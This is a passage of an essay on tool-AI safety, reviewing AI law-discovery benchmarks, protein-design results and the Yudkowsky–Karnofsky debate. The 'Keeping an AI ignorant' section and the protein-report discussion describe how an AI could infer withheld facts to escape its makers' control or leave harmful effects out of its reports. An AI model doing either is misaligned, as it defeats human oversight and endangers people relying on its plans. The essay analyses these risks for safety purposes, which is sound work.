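Yudkowsky went much further in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story in which people study a message from space bit by bit. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, its main claim is that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but was still extremely inefficient in an absolute sense. In the most famous passage, quoted in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, Yudkowsky wrote that an ideal reasoner connected to a webcam would be considering general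 relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 2.2 cm between the first frame and the third. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's result by less than one part in a billion, which over 2.2 cm is less than the width of an atom. No webcam could detect that, and a slightly different value for the strength of gravity would account for it anyway. The three frames therefore give no reason to prefer relativity to Newton's theory. Yudkowsky's claim can still be true, because he said only that relativity would be on the list. But a long enough list contains almost every theory, and a scientist needs to know which few to test.

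Zahavy's view could be tested by running a large model trained only on text from before 1907, once with the equivalence principle in its instructions and once without. If he is right, the model should get close to general relativity only when given the principle. If it succeeded both times, imagining a fall would not have been necessary. If it failed both times, the model might be too weak at mathematics. Hla's model was given the elevator thought experiment and still failed. This is weak evidence for Zahavy's claim, because the model could not do even the part he thinks a modern language model could manage.

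To support Yudkowsky's view, a system would have to rank relativity near the top of its list of candidate theories using only evidence from before 1907. It should also propose a measurement that would separate the theory from its rivals, as Einstein did with the bending of starlight. And it would have to run on a computer that people can build, because an ideal reasoner like Hutter's AIXI shows only what the evidence could support in principle, not what a real machine could infer from it.

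A more recent result counts somewhat against the idea that AI can only rearrange what it has read. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it relied on ideas already in the literature. But Mullainathan's own experiment with simulated planets supports Zahavy, because the model learned to predict orbits without finding Newton's law. The Erdős result is also in mathematics, and Zahavy limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences.

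Shalyt and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI could rediscover old theories from old evidence but find nothing comparable today. That would suggest the theories still missing are too complicated, or too hard to test, for anyone to find by Einstein's method.

### Keeping an AI ignorant

The designers of a planning oracle might try to make it safe by withholding a laboratory, any physics its task doesn't require, and information about the people who check its plans. *That Alien Message* is partly a warning against relying on this. The people in the story discover that they live in a simulation, and they learn enough about their makers' world from a trickle of data to escape the makers' control.

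Talkie was meant to know nothing from after 1930, but it still picked up some later information. A system that reasons well would be even harder to keep ignorant, because removing every mention of a fact would still leave other facts from which the system could infer it.

The protection would vary between fields. Brown contrasts general relativity with condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, where people often need an experiment to tell which theory is right. An oracle without a laboratory might get stuck there for as long as its owners refused to run the experiment. But the owners may not know in advance which dangerous ideas can be reached without experiments. If a model derives general relativity from texts written by 1906, developers should assume that it can also fill the gaps they left on purpose.

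## Finding unknown laws in simulated worlds

Old text is too scarce to train a leading model, so researchers who want to test the strongest models instead write simulations with invented physical laws, such as a force that reverses direction every few seconds. They ask a model to work out the law, which it could not have learned from a textbook.

NewtonBench, an early test of this kind, has 324 tasks made by altering known laws from 12 areas of physics, according to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). Gravity, for instance, might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. But the model is given the quantities that matter from the start and only has to find out how the formula has changed. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Wiemann, Smith and colleagues pointed out that real breakthroughs often depend on finding those quantities, and built worlds in which this is part of the problem.

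### Twenty-two worlds of moving particles

Some of the 22 worlds in DiscoverPhysics contain invisible particles or extra dimensions, and in one an "ether" pushes everything the same way. The instructions tell the model only that the laws of physics may differ from our own. It then has up to 16 rounds to experiment:

1. The model places test particles, choosing their positions, speeds and charges, and the times at which to measure them. A charge here is any property that sets how strongly a particle responds to a force, as mass does for gravity.
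2. The simulator moves the particles according to the hidden law and returns their paths with 5% random noise.
3. The model may propose a formula and have a program fit its constants to the data so far.
4. When it is ready or out of rounds, it submits the law as computer code, along with a short explanation.

To pass, the law must predict the paths of new particles with a mean squared error below 10% of the paths' variance. The explanation must also score at least 9 out of 10 when Claude Opus 4.6 grades it against a rubric that people wrote for each world. Eleven models made five attempts at every world.

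| Model | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 6.7 |

Four of the remaining five models never passed. Newer models have since come out, and the two top-scoring models ran at their default reasoning settings, so these scores are not an upper limit on what models can do.

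GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds than Opus 4.7. Its pass rate stopped improving beyond four rounds, while Opus 4.7's kept rising up to 16. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its constants.

The explanation score has a weakness. The designers built one world from a fractional Laplacian, an unusual mathematical operator, and Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law for it. Its predictions were almost perfect, but the judge gave it 5 out of 10 for not recognising the operator. In two dimensions, one version of that operator produces exactly an inverse-square force, and Qwen3.5's constant of 0.17 is close to the theoretical 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16. The model seems to have found the right law but failed because it described the law in ordinary words.

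### One world, two outcomes

In the oscillator world, one particle stays fixed and another moves around it. The force between them is proportional to cos(πt/2)/r, where *r* is the distance and *t* is the time since the start. It attracts for the first time unit, repels for the next two, attracts for two more, and so on.

In one run, Opus 4.7 began by taking measurements across a wide range of positions and times, and saw the velocities oscillate. In the second round it asked for much longer measurements to find the period. In the third it concluded that the force changes with time and requested a fit. The fit was good, so in the fourth round it submitted its law, which was correct.

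In another run, which differed only in the random seed, the same model began with a similar sweep. It guessed a steady 1/r attraction from the particles' initial motion, then requested measurements at very short times. These could not reveal the mistake, because over the first 0.2 time units a particle travels only about 0.8% less far under the changing force than under a constant one, a difference too small to see through the noise. At two time units, the force is back at full strength in the opposite direction. When the model's request for a fit failed because of an error, it measured at even shorter times. In the fifth round, with 11 rounds left, it submitted the wrong law with confidence, since all its later data agreed with it.

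In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026), a model writes itself lessons after practice runs. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's explanation score in the oscillator world from 0.52 to 0.85. The gain may overstate how much the model learned about experimenting, since lessons from earlier runs in the same world could include the law itself.

### Real laws and altered ones

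Success with invented particle forces may not carry over to the messy formulas that scientists use. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes 118 problems from current research in six disciplines and poses each in two ways.

In the real version, the model gets existing scientific data and looks for a formula that predicts held-back data better than the published ones do. For most measures of error, its score is

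1 − ½ × (error of the model's formula / error of the best published formula),

with a minimum of 0. A tie with the best published formula earns 0.5 and perfect prediction earns 1. A separate validity score gives the share of scientific requirements the formula meets, and falls to 0 if the model cheats, for example by submitting a lookup table.

For the parallel version, AI agents changed the structure of published formulas. For example, they added a term to a law of earthquake shaking to account for the energy the ground absorbs as the waves travel. The researchers built a simulator around each altered law, with noise modelled on the real data. In this version, the model starts without any data and decides what to measure. It scores 0.5 for recovering the published formula, 0.75 if it also finds most of the added terms, and 1 for the complete law.

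| Model (5 of 14) | Prediction, real | Validity, real | Structure, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3% | 82.9% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4% | 78.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.6% | 56.0% | 33.5% |

The published formulas are the only human baseline in any of the three benchmarks, and on average GPT-6 roughly matched them.

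Huang and colleagues also measured how much it helps models to have memorized the published formulas. Before showing the models any data, they described the variables of each problem and asked for the published formula. All 14 models could reproduce 11 of the formulas, and none could reproduce 46 others. In the parallel worlds, models recovered the published part of the law 92% of the time for the 11 famous formulas and 61% of the time for the 46 obscure ones. But they found the complete altered law only 12% to 13% of the time, however well known the original was. Every model recovered the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, but none found what the researchers had changed in it. GPT-6 did far better than average, recovering the complete law in 42% of all problems.

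A model can also find a good law and then discard it. In a parallel version of the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the gas builds up exponentially. GPT-5.5 fitted an exponential curve to it but then submitted a quadratic one, which scored 0.25. Weaker models do this more often. When GPT-5.4 mini had to pick the best of five formulas it had produced, 60% of the time it passed over one that was better on prediction or validity and no worse on the other.

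### A room with no assignment

The models in both benchmarks were told that there was a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withholds this information. Its framework, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with a few coloured balls and tells it to "explore freely and report what you learn". The model has up to 100 turns, in which it can push, throw and hold objects and design its own tools, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

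One of the 15 rooms has ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law. In one room heavy objects fall more slowly than light ones, and in another every third collision between the red and blue balls throws both into the air. A report counts as a discovery only if GPT-6.1 Sol judges that it states the law correctly, including when the law applies, and that the recorded experiments support every claim it makes.

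| Model (5 of 12) | Law correct | Evidence sufficient | Discovery (both) | Average turns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 86 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 11 |

GPT-6 Astra was the only model that made any discoveries. The percentages correspond to three runs in each of the 14 altered rooms, so it made 7 discoveries in 42 runs.

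A model could state the right law and still score zero, because one unsupported claim is enough to fail a report. Opus 5 stated the right law almost as often as Astra but failed the evidence check every time, as did six other models. No person checked the judge's decisions, and the judge comes from the company that makes the only successful model. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, compared their AI judges with five human experts and found that the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

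One room shows the difference between noticing an unexpected event and investigating it. A steady force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue ball when the red one started to move by itself. It postponed its planned collision test and timed the delay. Then it found the law by pushing the blue ball to see whether that would reset the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its planned tests. Even Astra found this law in only one run out of three.

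Yang and colleagues then told Astra there might be unusual laws and gave it a clue about each room. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. When Astra could not build tools, the rate fell to 4.8%. With only 42 runs in each condition, both differences could be due to chance. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because Astra still stopped after about 40.

### Where the attempts fail

Discovery in these worlds takes roughly four steps: noticing something odd, choosing an experiment, fitting a formula and explaining what is going on. Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 read the transcripts of 50 runs in which it or GPT-5.5 predicted badly, and name one main cause for each failure. Grouped by step, the causes are:

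| Step | Typical failures | Opus 4.7 (30 runs) | GPT-5.5 (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Dismissing a real effect as noise, ignoring signs of a bad fit | 6 | 2 |
| Choosing experiments | Testing only the favoured law, stopping too early | 11 | 1 |
| Fitting a formula | Code that contradicts the reasoning or breaks when particles nearly collide | 7 | 8 |
| Explaining | Never considering the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |

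The failures in fitting were mostly programming errors, since ordinary software can find the constants once it has the right formula. GPT-5.5 more often lacked the right idea, while Opus 4.7 more often experimented badly. The counts are small, and one of the two models classified its own mistakes.

Both models failed on the world with ten invisible particles, and neither ever suggested that such particles might exist. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured accelerations 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, a far larger discrepancy than the one that led astronomers to Neptune, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion.

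Models also have trouble telling true results from false ones. *InquiTree* (2026) inserted plausible false results into agents' experiments, and many models detected them at about the rate expected by chance. Some did worse during an investigation than when they saw the results out of context, perhaps because they were trying to keep their explanation coherent.

### Experiments and recorded data

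Yudkowsky's task was to solve scientific problems by looking over experimental data, which suggests that someone else has already collected the data. A mistake in LongChang's ordinary room shows how a model can go wrong when it collects the data itself. DeepSeek Flash gave a ball equal pushes on the bare floor and on a grey tile, and concluded that the tile had less friction because the ball went farther on it. But the ball was already moving before each push, and its starting speeds may have differed.

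Suppose a push adds 2 units of speed and friction slows the ball by 1 unit every second. A ball with speed *v* then slides v²/2 units. A ball pushed from rest slides 2²/2 = 2 units, but one already moving at speed 1 when pushed slides 3²/2 = 4.5 units. If every ball on the tile had that head start, either the head start or a tile with only 4/9 of the normal friction could explain the longer slide. More records of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because the tile and the head start always occur together. Statisticians call the head start a confounder. Product quality was the confounder in the example of ventures with and without videos.

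The model can determine whether the tile is slippery with one experiment, by stopping the ball on the tile before pushing it. The ball will then slide 2 units if the tile is ordinary and 4.5 if it is slippery. Recorded data would also be enough if some of the balls on the tile had happened to start at rest, and astronomers depend on finding such cases because they cannot experiment on planets.

GPT-6 Astra chose its experiments well in a room where balls exchange colours when they touch. Two collisions between a red ball and a blue one could not show whether the balls were exchanging colours or each flipping to the other colour. The model therefore made two red balls collide. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red.

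*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this habit into a procedure. The model keeps several rival laws and writes down what each one predicts. It then runs the experiment for which the predictions differ most, and revises or drops the laws that fail. On DiscoverPhysics, the procedure raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt pass rate from 7.3% to 56.4%, with fewer experiments. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 1.9% to 38.1%, so the weaker model with the procedure far outperformed the stronger one without it. The starting figure for GPT-5.5 is lower than the one Wiemann and colleagues reported, so only the comparison within this study is reliable.

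Experiments are useful even when the laws are familiar. Chandra and colleagues used two mechanical puzzles in which dropping a ball in the right place sets off a chain of collisions. In one of them, raising the ball by half a unit moved the landing point of another ball by 5.7 units, so knowing mechanics helps little without experiments. GPT-6 Astra alone solved 6% of the versions of one puzzle and none of the other. When it could run simulated trials and use lessons it had written during practice, it solved 100% and 76%, respectively.

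### Findings in real data

A simulator returns results in seconds, and its designers know the right answer. Faulty instruments and unknown causes affect real measurements, and people usually do much of the work before a model receives the data.

One modest success in Huang and colleagues' benchmark involved chillers, the machines that cool large buildings. None of the 14 models could reproduce the published formula for chiller efficiency from memory, but GPT-5.5 found a new formula that removed about 62% of the error left by the best published one. People had collected the measurements, and the benchmark's makers had selected the problem, prepared the data and specified the variables. The model contributed the formula, which may predict well without explaining why chillers behave as they do. On another problem, about gold nuclei absorbing neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max's formula predicted better than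 any other model's but included a peak that does not exist in the data.

Anthropic made a larger claim on 23 September 2026, when it announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery, in molecular biology, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026). The article notes that some people object to presenting AI as the discoverer, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. According to Newsroom America's summary of the magazine's reporting, biologists dispute the claim and call the pattern the agents found routine work. If the biologists are right, the agents can search real data for patterns but have not yet shown that they can recognise an important one. How much credit the agents deserve also depends on who chose the question and who decided that this pattern deserved attention.

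Physicists already use more specialised software to help them notice anomalies. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes programs that look for any statistical deviation in the data without assuming a particular theory. In gravitational-wave astronomy, such programs help identify kinds of sources missing from existing catalogues of signals, though people still have to work out what produced the signal.

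### Noticing what nobody asked about

A planning oracle needs the same ability to warn its users. Suppose a city asks for a plan to reduce traffic accidents, and the planner's simulation of the best plan also shows ambulances arriving four minutes later. Even an honest planner will leave the delay out of its report if it checks only the accident figures.

*Agon* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in an automated research system. A robot's control program ran for 1,280 trials without the robot ever touching the object it was supposed to handle. The log recorded every trial as a normal completion, and the research system did not detect the problem.

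Better instructions can solve only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra made more discoveries when it had a clue, but users can give a clue about a side effect only if they already suspect it. Asking the planner to report everything unusual would produce false alarms. In LongChang's ordinary room, 36% of the reports claimed an altered law that did not exist or gave an unsupported explanation of something normal. If a planner raised false alarms on a third of its harmless plans, its users would probably soon stop reading the warnings. Astra raised none in its three runs there, so models that notice more may also raise fewer false alarms, though three runs are very little evidence.

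## Designing proteins, and the distance from there to a molecular machine

The last task on Yudkowsky's list was to design a nanomachine. He did not say what kind, but in 2012 the word would have reminded many readers of Eric Drexler, an engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology famous. This task differs from finding a law of nature because its answer is an object that somebody has to build and that may not work.

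### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's objections

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and react when they happen to collide in the right way. Drexler proposed a machine, which he called a molecular assembler, that would hold a reactive molecule against a growing structure so that it bonds at one chosen spot. By 2003 he preferred to describe desktop factories, in which tiny arms would join molecules into small parts, and larger arms and conveyors would assemble the parts into products, including more factories. He expected these factories to be extremely productive, because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its movement about a million times as often.

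Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, presented an exchange of letters between Drexler and his best-known critic, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need fingers to control every atom in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler answered that no proposal had ever used such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to position the molecule, much as enzymes do. (Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things.)

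Smalley then wrote that enzymes work only in water and cannot make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. A dry assembler, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had developed. Drexler answered that if a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose a different product. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way the engineer wants. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

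Smalley overstated how much enzymes need water. Chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes keep working in other liquids with hardly any water. In a 2004 letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse that part of Smalley's argument. But rebutting it does not provide the missing reactions, and the doubt about how many of them would work has held up better. Kurzweil (2003) predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s, but nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described.

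The two men did agree that proteins do precise chemistry, and Drexler named protein engineering as one route to his factories. A protein is a chain built from 20 standard kinds of amino acid, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it can do. Living cells are full of protein machines. One of them, ATP synthase, spins like a motor while making the molecule that powers most of the cell's work. The ribosome, which builds proteins, reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids in the order they specify, so it is already a programmable assembler with a single type of product.

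Proteins are the closest thing to a nanomachine that a planner could design today. The planner would only have to output a sequence, and a commercial laboratory could make the molecule. Finding a good sequence is hard, because a chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences.

### What GPT-6 worked out for itself

Specialised AI models have dominated protein design for several years. They learn from known protein structures and cannot do much else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that general language models can now do part of this work with reasoning and ordinary code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 had to design minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein and blocking it. The experiment went like this:

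1. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structure of the target and designed a shape that might fit it. For a target called IL-7Rα, it first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support this interaction.
2. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, chose the amino-acid sequence for each shape.
3. Two more specialised models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered out the less promising candidates.
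4. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs and tested whether they attached to their targets.

Thirty-five did, or 10.9%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, gives the number for each target:

| Target | What it does in the body | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | Promotes inflammation | 18 |
| VEGF-A | Makes blood vessels grow | 8 |
| PD-L1 | Restrains immune cells | 5 |
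| IL-7Rα | Helps immune cells survive | 3 |
| TrkA | Helps nerve cells grow and sense pain | 1 |

No people designed binders for comparison, so the nearest baseline is RFdiffusion, a specialised program. Its designers reported a 19% success rate in 2023 on five targets, one of which was also IL-7Rα. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6's success rate is lower but says that such rates depend heavily on how strictly a team filters its designs and how it defines binding.

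The definition does matter a great deal. Chemists describe the strength of binding by the dissociation constant K, which is lower for tighter binders. With a binder at concentration C, the share of target molecules that it occupies is

C / (C + K).

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a dissociation constant of 10 nanomolar occupies half of its targets, and one with a constant of 1,000 nanomolar occupies only 1%. A laboratory may count both as successes, though the second would make a poor drug. Faisal notes that OpenAI's paper doesn't give these constants, so it doesn't show how tightly the 35 proteins bind.

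GPT-6.2 did much better at rewriting the sequences of proteins that already worked, which is easier because a shape that fits the target is already known. When it was given the structure of a known binder and asked for new amino acids, 85% of its designs for a target called MDM2 and 62% of those for VEGF-A still bound. The new VEGF-A sequences typically differed from the original in half of their amino acids. The model also redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions bound.

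The models were surprisingly bad at predicting protein structure, which sounds more basic than design. Given only an amino-acid sequence, OpenAI's best internal model predicted the complete structure with an average score of 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93. Yet the same internal model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8% on MotifBench, a computer test of designing a protein around a required feature. Drexler offered an explanation in 1981, when he argued that design could be easier than prediction because a designer can stick to regular shapes that fold reliably, while a predictor has to cope with whatever evolution produced.

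### Running the whole campaign

*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an August 2026 test in which Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 used specialised models to design protein binders from start to finish. Claude decided where on each target the binders should attach, ran the design programs, refined the candidates and chose 30 per target. People wrote its instructions, approved its requests for access and ordered the proteins.

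Two outside laboratories found 354 binders among 1,320 designs, with at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. When each model worked on many targets at once, 22.6% of Opus's designs and 26.7% of Mythos's succeeded. Mythos reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%. Opus designed binders for TNFα, a target on which several expert groups had failed, but Mythos, the generally stronger model, did not. None of the 90 designs for MBP, a smooth bacterial protein, was confirmed to bind.

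The human baseline came from public design contests. On the target RBX1, 40% of the designs Mythos made in its single-target sessions bound, compared with 3.7% of the contest entries, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry. But pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* points out that Claude had access to the entries for four of the six contests. It was told not to start from existing binders, but it could still have learned from them which part of a target to aim for.

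Claude's instructions were also unusually helpful. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) describes them as some 30,000 tokens of advice on how to run such a campaign, including which tools to use and which scores to trust. Horsman argues that Claude had not learned the physics of proteins and that the real advance was in coordinating existing tools. Coordination may matter more for a planning oracle than designing shapes unaided, since a planner can use specialised software.

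### Why first attempts fail as designs grow

If a design works with probability *p*, and designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each design has an 11% chance of success, testing 26 designs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one binder, because 0.89²⁶ is slightly less than 5%. An 11% success rate is therefore good enough for someone who needs only one binder and has a laboratory to test the designs.

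A machine is different because all its parts must work. Suppose that it has five new parts, each with an 11% chance. The chance that all of them work at the first attempt is 0.11⁵, about 1.6 in 100,000. An engineer who could test only finished machines would have to build about 186,000 of them for a 95% chance of success. If the engineer tests each part separately, 40 designs per part are enough for a 95% chance of getting all five, or 200 tests in total. (With 26 designs per part, the chance of getting all five would be 78%.)

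| New parts | All work first time, at 11% each | All work first time, at 35% each | Separate tests for a 95% chance, at 11% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 35% | 26 |
| 5 | 1.6 in 100,000 | 1 in 190 | 200 |
| 10 | 2.6 in 10 billion | 2.8 in 100,000 | 460 |

A planner that gets each part right 35% of the time, as Mythos does, would be more than 300 times as likely to get all five parts of a design right on the first try as one with an 11% success rate. But going from five parts to ten cancels most of that gain. If the planner can test each part separately, the number of tests only roughly doubles, so separate testing helps more as designs get larger.

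The independence assumption is optimistic. If Onava tested equal numbers of designs for each target, about 28% of those for IL-17A worked but under 2% of those for TrkA. For five parts with the five targets' success rates, the chance that every part works on the first try falls to about 2 in a million, and 26 designs for the hardest part would have only a one-in-three chance of including one that works. Parts that work alone may also interfere with each other, and the number of pairs that might clash grows from 10 with five parts to 1,225 with fifty. Binders are also easier to design than most of the parts a machine needs.

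Laboratory tests take time and money. Horsman guesses that testing Claude's designs cost at least $100,000. Automated laboratories may lower this cost. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, proposed experiments, learned from the results and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The Decoder notes that all the improvement was measured on one protein, and that only six of twelve others showed up in a standard test. People still had to handle the reagents and improve the protocols. One batch produced no protein because a unit-conversion error had left a plate containing only two sugars.

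Protein designers have no equivalent of the electronics engineer's catalogue of parts that reliably work together. In December 2025 Quilter, a company that makes AI for laying out circuit boards, reported that its software had laid out a small Linux computer with 843 components in a week, and that the computer started on the first attempt. By the company's count, people spent 38.5 hours on the project, compared with an estimated 428 for doing it by hand. People had supplied the circuit diagram, so the software only had to decide where everything went. For a board like this to have a 90% chance of working, each component and its connections can fail only about once in 8,000 times. Engineers can achieve this because manufacturers have already tested the components and the rules for connecting them are known.

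### From a stable shape to a machine

Protein design tasks generally get harder as a design has to meet more requirements at once. Published work from 2025 and 2026 includes strong results on the easier tasks and partial results on the hardest.

1. For a stable fold, the chain must settle into one shape and stay there. In 2025 a team at Nanjing University reported designed proteins that kept their structure after heating to 150 °C and withstood several times the pulling force that unfolds part of titin, a protein that makes muscle elastic.
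2. For binding, the surface must also match that of another molecule. Anthropic's 14 targets out of 15 are among the best results, and its binders for at least four of the targets were as tight as the best on record, or tighter.
3. Catalysis, the work of enzymes, requires a protein to hold a molecule while its bonds change, which may take several steps that each need a slightly different arrangement of atoms. In 2025 the laboratory of David Baker at the University of Washington designed enzymes that split a type of chemical bond called an ester. The best had an efficiency of 2.2 × 10⁵ per molar per second, similar to that of a typical natural enzyme, though the test molecules were unusually easy to split.
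4. Controlled motion needs at least two stable shapes and a route between them. Baker's group achieved a simple version in 2025 with a protein that lets go of its partner when a third molecule attaches and forces it to change shape. This made the partners separate up to 5,700 times as fast.
5. An assembled machine must combine many parts and use energy to move in a chosen direction. University of Washington researchers have designed hollow cages that assemble themselves from as many as 960 protein units, published in *Nature* in 2025, but the cages have no working parts. An earlier design from the same university had an axle inside a ring, which turned at random because it had no fuel to drive it one way.

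Going from motion to a machine is a large step because surrounding molecules constantly knock parts back and forth at this scale. Movement is therefore easy to get, but a motor must also control its direction by taking in fuel at the right moment of each cycle and blocking the backward step. ATP synthase does this, so it is clearly possible with proteins. Drexler's dry factory would be another large step, because designers could no longer rely on the water-based chemistry that makes proteins fold. He said it would take a coordinated engineering effort to develop parts that work together, and that a collection of separate science projects would not be enough.

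### Checking a protein before making it

In 2012 Yudkowsky could cite the folding of a cancer-curing protein as an example of a claim that people could not verify for themselves. That is much less true now. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratory methods determine them, work for which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker. Someone who receives a sequence from an oracle can now run it through a free prediction program and compare the result with the promised shape, often within minutes.

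People still cannot verify the fold themselves, because they are relying on a second AI. If that AI is independent, this is much better than relying on the oracle's claim. But designers routinely use structure predictors to filter their candidates, so every finished design scores well on the predictor that selected it, including designs it scored wrongly. The search in Ataraxos had the same weakness when it exploited the errors of its own network. A reviewer should therefore use a different predictor, although most predictors were trained on the same public database of structures and may make some of the same errors.

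In the OpenAI experiment, all 322 designs had passed the computer checks, but 287 showed no sign of binding, which gives a rough measure of how much the checks miss. Some may have folded wrongly or clumped together, while others may have had the right shape but a poor fit. Results like this explain why OpenAI called computer tests "often of limited value" when it was developing an earlier protein model. A laboratory still has to find out whether cells can make the protein, whether it stays dissolved, how tightly it binds and whether binding has any useful effect.

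Laboratory tests can also go wrong. Anthropic dropped one of its original 16 targets because the protein clumped and stuck to things indiscriminately, which made the results meaningless. Even a perfect binding test would leave most of the oracle's claim unchecked, since a protein that attaches to a molecule involved in cancer may do nothing for the patient.

### More than the reader sees

Protein design can help people find medicines or cause harm, and the software cannot always detect which use is intended. Anthropic calls this kind of research dual-use. In August 2026 it was withholding protein design from general users of Claude Fable 5 while it worked on an access programme for scientists. OpenAI said it could reserve the most sensitive biological abilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted users. These restrictions also slow honest researchers, and they do not apply to the many specialised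 design programs that anyone can download. The need for a laboratory is a second barrier, because companies that make DNA can check who is ordering it and what it is for. Cheaper automated laboratories would weaken that barrier unless they make similar checks.

A well-meant design can be dangerous too. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received a new antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. Within hours, all six were seriously ill and their organs began to fail. The antibody had bound the protein its designers intended, but knowing its target had given reviewers little idea of what it would do. Researchers later traced the different reactions in people and monkeys to a type of immune cell that carries this protein in people but not in the monkeys.

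An oracle's report on a protein would have the same gap. It might truthfully state that the design binds its target and include a laboratory result to prove it. But human genes encode about 20,000 other proteins. If a design had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sticking to each of them, it would have an 86% chance of sticking to at least one. Reviewers can test the most likely of these interactions, but not every effect in every tissue, and they will usually start with the ones the report mentions. An oracle that had overlooked a harmful effect, or had a reason to leave it out, would direct their attention away from it. Other checks on a plan help only if they do not depend on the planner's list of what to check.

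## Whether reading the plan before acting on it keeps people safe

Karnofsky expected a tool to be safer than an agent because people would see its plan before acting on it and could refuse it. The chance to refuse adds little safety unless readers can recognise a bad plan, so much depends on how the tool reports its plan and what people can do with the report.

### The true reason for a move

A complete report of how an AI chose its plan would often be too long to be useful. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* gives the example of Deep Blue, whose true reason for a move is its whole search tree. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, or about 36 billion in three minutes. A person reading one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to read them all.

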